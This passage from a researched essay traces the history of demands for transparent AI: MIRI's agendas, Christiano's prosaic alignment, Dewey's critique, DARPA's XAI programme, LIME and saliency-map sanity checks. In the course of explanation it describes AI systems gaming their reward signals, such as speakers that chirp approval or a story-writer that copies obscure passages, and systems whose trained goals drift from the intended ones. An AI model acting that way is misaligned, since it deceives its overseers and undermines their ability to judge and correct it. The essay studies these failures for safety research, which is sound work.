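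Yudkowsky had answered both points by email, writing that the problem affects supervised learning in general, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and that a tank classifier the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake. Six days later, in a second email under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell a smiley from a face because the two pictures consist of different numbers, but those numbers don't determine whether either picture should count as a smile.

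In Yudkowsky's example, the training data contain three human smiles, labelled plus, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled minus. Years later the AI encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. Under one rule only the two human smiles are plus, and under another the smileys are plus as well. Both rules fit all fifteen training examples. Greater intelligence would not help the AI choose between them, because the right choice depends on what the programmers wanted. He concludes that if people do not understand how the AI classifies the training examples, its method may be very different from theirs, and they will find out only when the circumstances change.

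This is the problem of the counting network and the differencing network again, with much more at stake.

Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that a trained system would pick the wrong rule. Neither man had much evidence about how often learning methods pick the rule people had in mind, which is an empirical question. Hibbard had meanwhile changed his proposal so that the AI would keep using people's agreement to relearn what happiness is. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI might make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" People still argue about the exchange. Critics say that modern language models handle such categories well, and defenders reply that an AI can know what people mean by happiness without pursuing it.

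Hibbard also wanted transparency, but he meant openness to the public. He argues in *Open Source AI* that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI are in effect agents for all of humanity, and that they will face an intense temptation to serve themselves. Agents stay honest when the people they represent can see their decisions and circumstances, so he wanted open source designs that anyone could study and open political debate about what the systems were for.

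Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, as Yudkowsky hoped to. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this made no difference, because an AI's intentions have to exist in some physical machine. Without a guarantee, he thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws.

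Publishing a design does help to expose a dishonest builder. It helps less with a system that its own builders cannot read.

### The rejected mortgage applicant

The institute's other demands concerned machines that did not exist, but in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky give an example closer to ordinary life. They imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When someone submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

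Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a bank whose algorithm rejects applicants in a way that tracks race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or was produced by an evolutionary algorithm, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. If it is a decision tree, an auditor can read its branches. Suppose one branch rejects applicants who were born or used to live in certain districts. The auditor may notice that these districts are mostly poor and that many black applicants come from them. The bank can then remove the branch, since it uses addresses in a way that tracks race.

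The ten test applications had already revealed the discrimination without anyone looking inside the algorithm. An auditor who suspected that the neural network used addresses could also resubmit an application with only the address changed and see whether the decision changed. But the auditor would have to guess what to change, which is hard when a form has hundreds of entries that may matter only in combination. With a small tree, the auditor can read which entries the algorithm uses. The tree shows only that the algorithm uses addresses, though, and someone still has to know the city to see why that matters.

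Who needs the understanding has also changed. An applicant or an auditor wants grounds to challenge a decision and can get them by finding one bad question, but establishing that a self-improving machine is safe would require more than that.

### Checking what a system is trying to do

Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that nobody will be able to predict a general AI's behaviour in detail. They compare it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. There are far too many chess positions for its programmers to have stored a good move for each one. Even if they had, the program would have played no better than they could. To build a better player, they had to give up predicting its moves, though they could still be confident that the moves would tend to lead towards a win.

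Designers of a general AI would be in a similar position. They could not check how it behaves in every situation, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad but find it hard to see what other guarantee there could be. The promise is worthless unless it is based on a verification procedure that no unsafe AI could pass.

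This requires near certainty about the system's goal, but nobody has to follow each step of its reasoning. For Deep Blue, the goal was easy to specify, because the rules of chess define a win exactly and the programmers wrote the goal in themselves. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "not harmful to humans". And if a system has learned its goal from examples, as in Hibbard's proposal, someone has to find that goal in the system's numbers. The clean goal system of 2001 would have made the goal easier to find, but Yudkowsky had since given up that design without offering a finished replacement.

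### Capability against transparency

Muehlhauser's 2013 survey, written a year before MIRI published its research agenda, takes a more practical approach. He found it hard to identify a consensus, so he presents what he calls a common view, which is that testing gives some confidence in any system and a transparent system allows further checks. But many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. He quotes Nusser, who observes that neural networks and similar methods predict well but are hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well.

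MYCIN avoided this trade-off, but its job was narrow and human experts could supply its rules. Nobody could write such rules for recognising a face. Muehlhauser argues that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and especially in general AI. This is easy to accept in principle but harder for a developer whose competitors use the more capable method, and Muehlhauser does not explain how to persuade such a developer.

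He advises investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods clearer. For the transparent methods, he points to the formal methods that Fox favoured, which engineers already use for parts of flight control systems, pacemakers and operating systems. For the opaque ones, he mentions rule extraction and a technique that finds which inputs would most strongly activate a particular unit in a network. Yudkowsky's chapter had treated the opacity of neural networks mainly as a reason to avoid them, but by 2013 the institute was recommending that people also try to reduce it.

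Muehlhauser also questions the usual division into transparent and opaque methods. He asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. For example, US forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 partly because a ship's missile system had an unclear display, and MYCIN would have been much harder to follow without its WHY and HOW commands.

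His doubt about very large rule systems is more serious for anyone who hopes to build a powerful AI from readable parts. He asks whether 100,000 rules would be any more transparent than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose links show how those facts affect each other's probabilities. A user can at least query the network for the probability of some fact, which may not be possible with the rules. But a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be as hard to read as a large neural network. Clancey's trouble with MYCIN suggests that rule systems become hard to understand well below 100,000 rules.

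## How deep learning displaced the hope for a transparent design

A year before Muehlhauser asked whether anyone could follow 100,000 rules, a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers won the ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network, AlexNet, at the University of Toronto. Programs in the contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet's guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

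### Image recognition and Go

Most earlier programs for recognising images relied on features that people had designed, such as ways of describing the edges around a point, and learned only how to assign labels based on those features. AlexNet learned the features as well. The contest draws on a database of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand, so people supplied the correct answers, whereas doctors had supplied MYCIN's rules. AlexNet's learned behaviour is stored in about 60 million numbers, and reading them all would probably not explain how it recognises an image.

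Before 2012, a supporter of transparent design could hope that opaque methods would soon reach their limit, and that understanding hard problems such as vision would lead to better systems. AlexNet made that much harder to believe, because it replaced parts that people understood with parts that nobody did, and made about two fifths fewer errors than its closest rival. The result showed that a developer who insisted on a readable vision system would have fallen far behind, though not that such a system was impossible.

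In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists AlphaGo among the recent advances in machine learning and describes it as combining deep networks, which learned from examples and rewards, with a method of simulating possible continuations. One network suggested moves worth considering and another estimated who was winning. Programmers and chess experts had largely written the formula that Deep Blue used to score chess positions. Nobody had a comparable formula for Go, and even the best players cannot fully explain how they judge a position, so AlphaGo's makers let training produce that judgement.

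AlphaGo weakened the expectation of a transparent design in planning, as AlexNet had in vision. People see without knowing how they do it, so AlexNet's success still left room to expect that planning would require parts someone understood. AlphaGo planned, and much of its skill was in trained weights. Its search through possible moves was well understood, since programmers had used such searches for decades and the rules of Go define a win exactly. AlphaGo's makers knew what problem it was solving and why looking ahead would help, but they could not say why the network's estimate of a particular position was right.

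Deep Blue and AlphaGo were far from the kind of AI that worried MIRI. In 2018 it remarked that such programs reason about a much simpler abstract world, such as a Go board, so people need not worry about them taking over, even on implausibly powerful computers.

### What MIRI asked for in 2014

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that developers could not add safety to opaque methods at the last minute. MIRI turned this warning into a list of research problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda published between AlexNet and AlphaGo. The main part of the agenda begins with a description of a strange piece of electronics.

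In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search program, whose task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit would have passed a test of its output, but it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein note that the algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. The designers would have left out the radio waves.

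They expected a superhuman AI to find shortcuts that would make the radio look trite, and possibly to cause a catastrophe with one. For such a system, they argue, it is not enough to combine tests with a gut feeling that it will go on working elsewhere, "even if the testing is extensive." People also need a formal understanding, which has two parts:

1. an understanding of precisely what problem the system is intended to solve
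2. an understanding of precisely why this practical system is expected to solve that abstract problem

The radio's makers lacked the second part, and arguably some of the first, since nobody had specified that the circuit had to generate its own signal. Soares and Fallenstein thought work on the second part had to wait for practical designs for smarter-than-human AI, but work on the first could begin immediately.

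Researchers who hoped for a transparent design took the theory of computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess in terms of trees and backtracking, the ideas Poe was missing. The tree contains every possible sequence of moves, and backtracking works from the ends of the games back to the present position.

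A much smaller game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones can take them all and win. A player facing three must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player facing four or five can leave the opponent with three and win. By the same reasoning, the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones is a multiple of three.

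A program can therefore play perfectly with a single instruction: divide the number of stones by three and take the remainder. Anyone can read and follow this instruction, but it doesn't mention winning or explain why it works, so a reader who has only the program has a transparent system without a theory of it. Chess has far too many positions for a computer to work through the whole tree, so practical programs use rules of thumb to judge the positions where they stop searching. Shannon's account at least establishes what those rules are meant to estimate. Soares and Fallenstein say that without this account, it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in the rules.

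Soares and Fallenstein were asking for more than readable code. They even left out program verification, the kind of proof that Fox favoured, because many researchers were already working on it. Such a proof first needs a specification, and they were trying to work out what that specification should be for an AI that acts in the real world.

The closest existing theory came from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor. It receives one bit at a time and predicts the next by considering every environment that a computer could simulate and favouring the simpler ones. But the predictor is outside the environment it predicts, and nobody had a version of the theory for a real AI, which runs on a computer that is part of the world it is reasoning about.

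Specifying goals raised another problem. Suppose someone wants an AI to produce diamond, defined by its atomic structure, and the AI's model of the world is an arbitrary program. To tell how much diamond the AI expects to produce, they have to find the atoms in that program, which is harder if the program uses different physics from the definition. People trying to read a trained network also have to find where it represents the things they care about.

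Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that people might build general AI without the understanding Soares and Fallenstein wanted. They claimed only that certain theoretical insights have to come before the application when mistakes can kill people. AlphaGo's success was not evidence against that claim, but it suggested there might be less time to find those insights.

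### Half of MIRI's time

In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* that its researchers would spend about half their time on a second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, and the rest on the first. MIRI intended the second agenda for the case in which advanced AI arrives relatively soon and descends fairly directly from current machine learning.

MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes the agenda as assuming that future systems will probably still depend heavily on something like deep learning, and that general AI may well arrive within a couple of decades. The speaker was not confident of either assumption but thought both plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

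Taylor and colleagues still wanted strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. But some of the problems they posed no longer required anyone to understand the finished system. One was to build a classifier that detects when its training examples do not settle an answer. In their version of the tank story, a network separates Soviet from American tanks by the brightness of the photographs. A better classifier would detect that its training examples included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would request clarification.

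The talk describes a method for this called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The learner keeps a set of candidate rules that fit the examples so far. For each new input, it either gives an answer or returns "don't know" and receives a label from a person. It fails if any answer is off by more than a fixed margin, and it should return "don't know" as rarely as possible.

Suppose the candidates are the counting network and the differencing network from the first section. For the input (0, 1), both output 1, so the learner outputs 1. When both inputs are 0.5, one network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so the learner queries the person. The person's answer is evidence against one of the candidates, so the learner can handle the ambiguity without anyone inspecting the weights.

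This works only if the right rule is among the candidates. If every candidate in the tank example depended on brightness, they would all give the same wrong answer for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and the learner would be confident in it. The known guarantees also cover only small sets of rules or simple linear rules, which excludes networks like AlexNet.

Another problem on the list, informed oversight, is closer to the older demand. Suppose an AI writes stories and a person rewards it for good ones. It might copy passages from obscure books, which is easier to do than to detect. The proposed remedy is to train the system to produce a report with each story to help the person judge it. MYCIN explained its advice by printing the rules it had used. A trained network's report, however, is another output, so someone has to work out why the report should be any more trustworthy than the story.

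### Prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher who soon became one of the main critics of MIRI's approach, went further in November 2016. He argued that alignment research should focus on "prosaic" AI, meaning general AI that people build with known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works.

He did not think such an AI would be safe. He imagined a company run by a powerful reinforcement learning system that maximises the company's profit. Shareholders might benefit while they controlled the system's hardware and rewards, but nobody knew how to make such a system pursue what they actually wanted. He also expected people to learn little about safety from building one, and agreed with MIRI that success at building AI does not bring the understanding needed to make it safe.

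He disagreed about what to do next. He put the probability of prosaic AI above 10%, and said one lesson of the previous 30 years was how well learning with lots of data and computation can do against approaches that require understanding "how to think." Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are trained networks, so 10% looks like a very conservative lower bound.

Researchers could also start immediately, since they already knew roughly what the training procedures would look like. Christiano answered the objection that the details might change by estimating how much researchers would gain from waiting. If there were five equally likely versions of the future technology, each needing a completely different solution, researchers who waited to find out which one was coming would have one problem to solve instead of five, so their work would be at most five times as efficient. They would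 gain less if one version were much more likely than the others.

MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such a claim is hard to establish, because it covers every method anyone might ever think of, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the claim were true, it would be extremely important to know, because developers could not count on catching up on safety after building the AI, and good evidence of this might persuade them to coordinate or to choose another technology.

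That is a strong reason to do the research, even for someone who expects it to fail. The research also changes what people are supposed to understand. Christiano wanted a training method that people had good reason to trust, and he hoped to find one without first having a theory of the reasoning it would produce.

### Whether anyone can align a messy system

Jessica Taylor, first author on MIRI's 2016 agenda, tried to set out the intuitions behind this disagreement. She framed it as a choice between working on aligning "messy" AI, such as a trained network, and developing "principled" AI based on something like probability theory.

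She attributes to MIRI the view that problems that look messy often have simple principles that nobody has found yet. If an AI approximates an idealised procedure, such as working back through a game tree, people can explain its choices because they can imagine going through the same steps. A network might learn to predict accurately whether mathematical statements are true, but that would leave unanswered how one ought to reason about statements nobody has proved. She writes that without a principled account, it is hard to see what could justify concluding that the AI is aligned.

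Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles, such as evolution, and an enormous amount of detail. The success of deep learning is some evidence for this. Safety researchers are also a small fraction of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a better way of building AI than everyone else put together. It would be more useful to find a method for producing an aligned version of whatever works, or a clear reason why no such method can exist.

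Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted that anyone would find a clear reason of this kind. He thought aligned systems would cost more to design, maintain and secure for many separate, messy reasons, so researchers might never get a result that would convince developers to stop. Christiano answered that he hoped for a method whose extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the AI project. He expected to find one for some kinds of AI and not for others, and conceded that one difficult case, optimising translations against a model of human judgement, might make his most ambitious goal impossible.

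Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling and thought they could work together, with theory supplying idealised methods of reasoning and training making them practical. The argument never really ended, and *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview summary from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI are messy and that nobody has made them precise.

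### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 he published his view of the core of the 2014 agenda, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He had spent more than 100 hours with colleagues trying to write down the case for it.

Dewey's best version of the argument starts from the premise that people may be unable to intervene once some AI systems become capable enough. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes in designing one, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories were unsatisfying. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless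 they have a description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that description, and he quantified his doubts.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Other research, especially on teaching AI to reason from human examples and feedback, looks more promising | about 75% |
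| A mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| A mature theory would significantly help, given reasonable amounts of other research | about 10% |

Dewey's main evidence was that he could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems. The obvious candidate, Solomonoff's ideal predictor, did not seem to have been applied to real systems. Few AI researchers supported the work either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers on these topics, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical research. Dewey wondered whether MIRI's unusual style had put the reviewers off. He thought it had led philosophers to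 neglect MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered good philosophy. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them, so he gave their opinion considerable weight.

Dewey preferred the alternative of training AI to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. The AI would not have to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted Christiano's point that even a vague understanding of people is enough to work out that they would not approve of being killed. He also expected that if a lack of theory did cause serious problems, some would show up in earlier, weaker systems, while there was still time to respond.

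Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that Dewey's summary was decent but that he would put the point about mistakes differently. Some early design decisions look small but turn out to be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not think an AI had to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He expected that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working or make it misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He worried that they would then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

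This reply is a large concession. If the most likely failures are visible before they do harm, testing is more useful than the story of the radio suggests, and the argument for theory depends on how hard those failures are to repair. On the lack of precedents, Soares discussed AIXI, a theory that extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that also acts. He argued that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and he offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. Their theories helped people build things, but they are at best a partial answer to Dewey's request for cases in which a complete theory helped to make an AI system work as intended.

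Dewey still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, because few others would fund it and he thought a 10% chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was justified some support. He thought 1% would be too low an estimate of that chance. He was ambivalent about paying for the programme to grow.

### A replacement for gradient descent

MIRI had begun a more ambitious project in 2017. According to its 2018 update, some of its researchers were looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation, which they wanted to be transparent from the start, to replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

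This research was MIRI's most direct attempt yet to offer an alternative to deep learning. The method had to be as broadly applicable as deep learning, but it didn't need to be faster or more efficient. The researchers were looking for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition," without going back to hand-written rules. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning. MIRI warned that the work would not soon produce systems that could do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats.

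MIRI judged the work by "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have explained coherently what happens when someone subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today can, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI thought that terms such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task were similarly confused, and that nobody could design a safe AI while thinking in those terms.

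MIRI did not expect this confusion to prevent people from building general AI, since evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works. But evolution selected only for passing on genes, and it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. MIRI feared that a system trained by gradient descent could end up with goals just as far from the ones its developers trained it for. It said that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave a general AI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

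MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. It could not tell in advance whether its insights would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with upper and lower bounds, so that a number between 4 and 9 has a square root between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and discoveries of this sort would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, helped people develop machine learning. MIRI acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge or contribute to its work. Even its own evidence of progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations.

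### The results in 2020

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they thought AI safety had a deadline and the work was moving too slowly to meet it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than the institute had expected.

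A lack of money does not seem to have been the problem. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year, and Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million. The verdict applied only to the research directions MIRI had started in 2017, and work on the theoretical problems of the 2014 agenda continued. MIRI's leaders remained quite pessimistic about most other people's proposals, so they were not conceding that Christiano had been right. Some researchers, including Soares, still had hope for the theory behind the failed project.

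In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

### Refuted, too slow or overtaken

Deep learning refuted the hope that opaque methods would stop improving before they became powerful, but the demand for understanding did not depend on that hope. In 2001 Yudkowsky had already allowed that people might build AI without a finished theory, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein warned of this. To prove this demand mistaken, someone would have had to show that developers can justify confidence in a dangerous system without knowing why it works. AlexNet's error rate is not evidence of that. Dewey, who was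 sceptical of MIRI's theory, still wanted some description of what an advanced AI was doing.

MIRI's failure is also poor evidence that a transparent alternative to gradient descent is impossible. A small institute tried for about three years, its own director could not say what went wrong, and outsiders cannot check because most of the work was private. The failure does suggest that such an alternative would be expensive and slow to develop, which in practice may matter almost as much as whether it is possible. Slow progress was part of the reason MIRI abandoned its attempt.

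Across the field, deep learning overtook the older demand for transparent design. That demand included understanding a design before running it, which became unrealistic once companies were training and running large networks without waiting for a theory. The first part of the 2014 definition still applied, since people still have to decide what problem an AI should solve. The second part, why a particular system should be expected to solve that problem, became a question about existing networks that anyone with the weights could experiment on. Chris Olah, who helped lead another safety agenda at Google in 2016, thought the way to answer it was to look inside the trained networks and interpret them.

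## Explaining single decisions of trained models

Looking inside a trained network takes specialists a great deal of time, and most people who rely on a network will never do it. An intelligence analyst who receives a warning, or a customer turned down by a phone company, usually wants only the reason for that one output. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited researchers to build AI that could explain its decisions to its users. The same year, the European Union adopted a data protection law that mentions a right to such explanations.

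### What DARPA asked for

While working at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, Jason Matheny used to ask its analysts whether they would use a computer model that forecast events such as weapons tests. He recalls in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* that they were enthusiastic, provided they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. If it predicted that North Korea was about to bomb Alaska, they did not want to be left suspecting that the model was wrong without knowing why or how.

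DARPA designed its Explainable AI (XAI) programme to help end users better understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) give this goal in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, and date the plan to 2015 and the research to the four years from 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an end user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. That person should be able to get answers to questions such as "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

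The second question is about the whole system, since nobody can tell from one decision when a system will fail. But users would see the system's recommendations one at a time, and in the programme's main test condition they received an explanation with each.

Programs like MYCIN could print a trace of their reasoning, but Gunning and Aha thought such traces had not met users' needs, because summarising a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it. A full trace of a neural network would be far less useful. Alan Fern, who led one of the funded projects, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that no human could interpret it. So from the start, the programme's researchers aimed for explanations that users could read, even though these would be incomplete.

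DARPA suggested three ways to make AI models explainable. Researchers could change how networks learn, so that they pick up features that are easier to explain. They could use models with a readable structure. Or they could use what DARPA called model induction, which meant experimenting on any finished model from the outside to infer a simpler, approximate one.

The programme judged explanations by their effects on users. It planned to compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and to measure their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted the system when they should. This was an advance on the MYCIN study, in which the judges never saw an explanation.

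*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's DARPA presentation from the end of the programme, reports mixed results from user studies involving 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. But explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong.

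People can evidently like explanations that don't help them. Explanations can also serve one purpose but not another. In one of the studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how a program detects a collapsed lung. They could predict the program's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. Predicting the answer might help doctors decide when to overrule the program, but it doesn't mean they diagnose patients more accurately.

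### How LIME works

The best-known example of model induction is probably LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. TREPAN had imitated a whole network with one decision tree. LIME imitates a model only in the neighbourhood of one input, which is easier for much the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. It works like this:

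1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, grey out the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
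5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that copies with large weights count most. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few parts.

The numbers in that sum are the explanation. A large positive number means the part pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative number means the part pushed the model away from it.

In symbols, let f be the model, x the input and g a candidate for the simple model. LIME chooses the g that minimises

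L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply allow up to a fixed number of parts and forbid any more. L measures how badly g matches f near x:

L = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a list of 0s and 1s recording which parts each copy keeps. The weight is πx(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

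Let f be the small network from the first section, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose someone wants to know why it outputs 0 for the input (1, 1). This input has two parts that can be removed, so only four copies are possible. Let D be the number of inputs switched off, and set σ² to about 1.44, so that switching off one input halves the weight.

| Copy | Network's answer | Weight | Answer of the fitted model |
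|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0625 | 1.52 |

The best weighted sum is g = 1.52 − 0.71·x1 − 0.71·x2, so both inputs count equally against an answer of 1. This is correct near (1, 1), where switching off either input raises the answer. It is badly wrong for (0, 0), but that copy has so little weight that the error barely affects the fit. If all four copies had the same weight, the best fit would be the flat 0.5 from the first section, and the explanation would be that neither input matters.

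In the case of (0, 1), only the second input is on. Removing it changes the answer from 1 to 0, so it gets a coefficient of +1. The same input therefore has opposite effects on the answer in the two cases, and both explanations are correct where they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features can matter locally without mattering globally, and vice versa. They also provide a procedure that picks a varied set of explanations for a user to read, which would help reveal this kind of conflict. It would not reveal the mechanism, because LIME, like TREPAN, cannot tell this network from the differencing network.

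### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image the classifier relied on.

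| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This error resembles the one in the tank story, but this time people caught it. Seeing the same photographs twice may explain some of the change, but probably not the whole rise from 12 to 25 in the number of people who mentioned snow.

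Another of their experiments involved an error that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% right on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On websites about the same two subjects, it got only 57.3% right. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored worse on the held-back posts, at 88.6%, but better on the websites, at 69.0%. Someone who went by the test score would have chosen the wrong version. After seeing the explanations, people with no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the right one.

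In both experiments, the explanations gave people a reason to reject a model. Explanations are a weaker basis for accepting one, because sensible explanations for ten photographs don't rule out a senseless one for the eleventh. Ribeiro and colleagues do sometimes treat explanations as a reason to trust a model. When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they write that this kind of explanation enhances trust because the network is not acting unreasonably. A single example seems like weak evidence for that conclusion.

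LIME can also explain a decision only in terms of parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches of the photograph would not explain this label, because no patch is responsible for it.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the network

Researchers often explain an image classifier's decision with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps can look convincing, for example when the outline of a bird stands out against a dark background. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps would look different if the network had learned nothing.

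The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the network learned is left. A map that explains the network should change completely. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise the shuffled labels but does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

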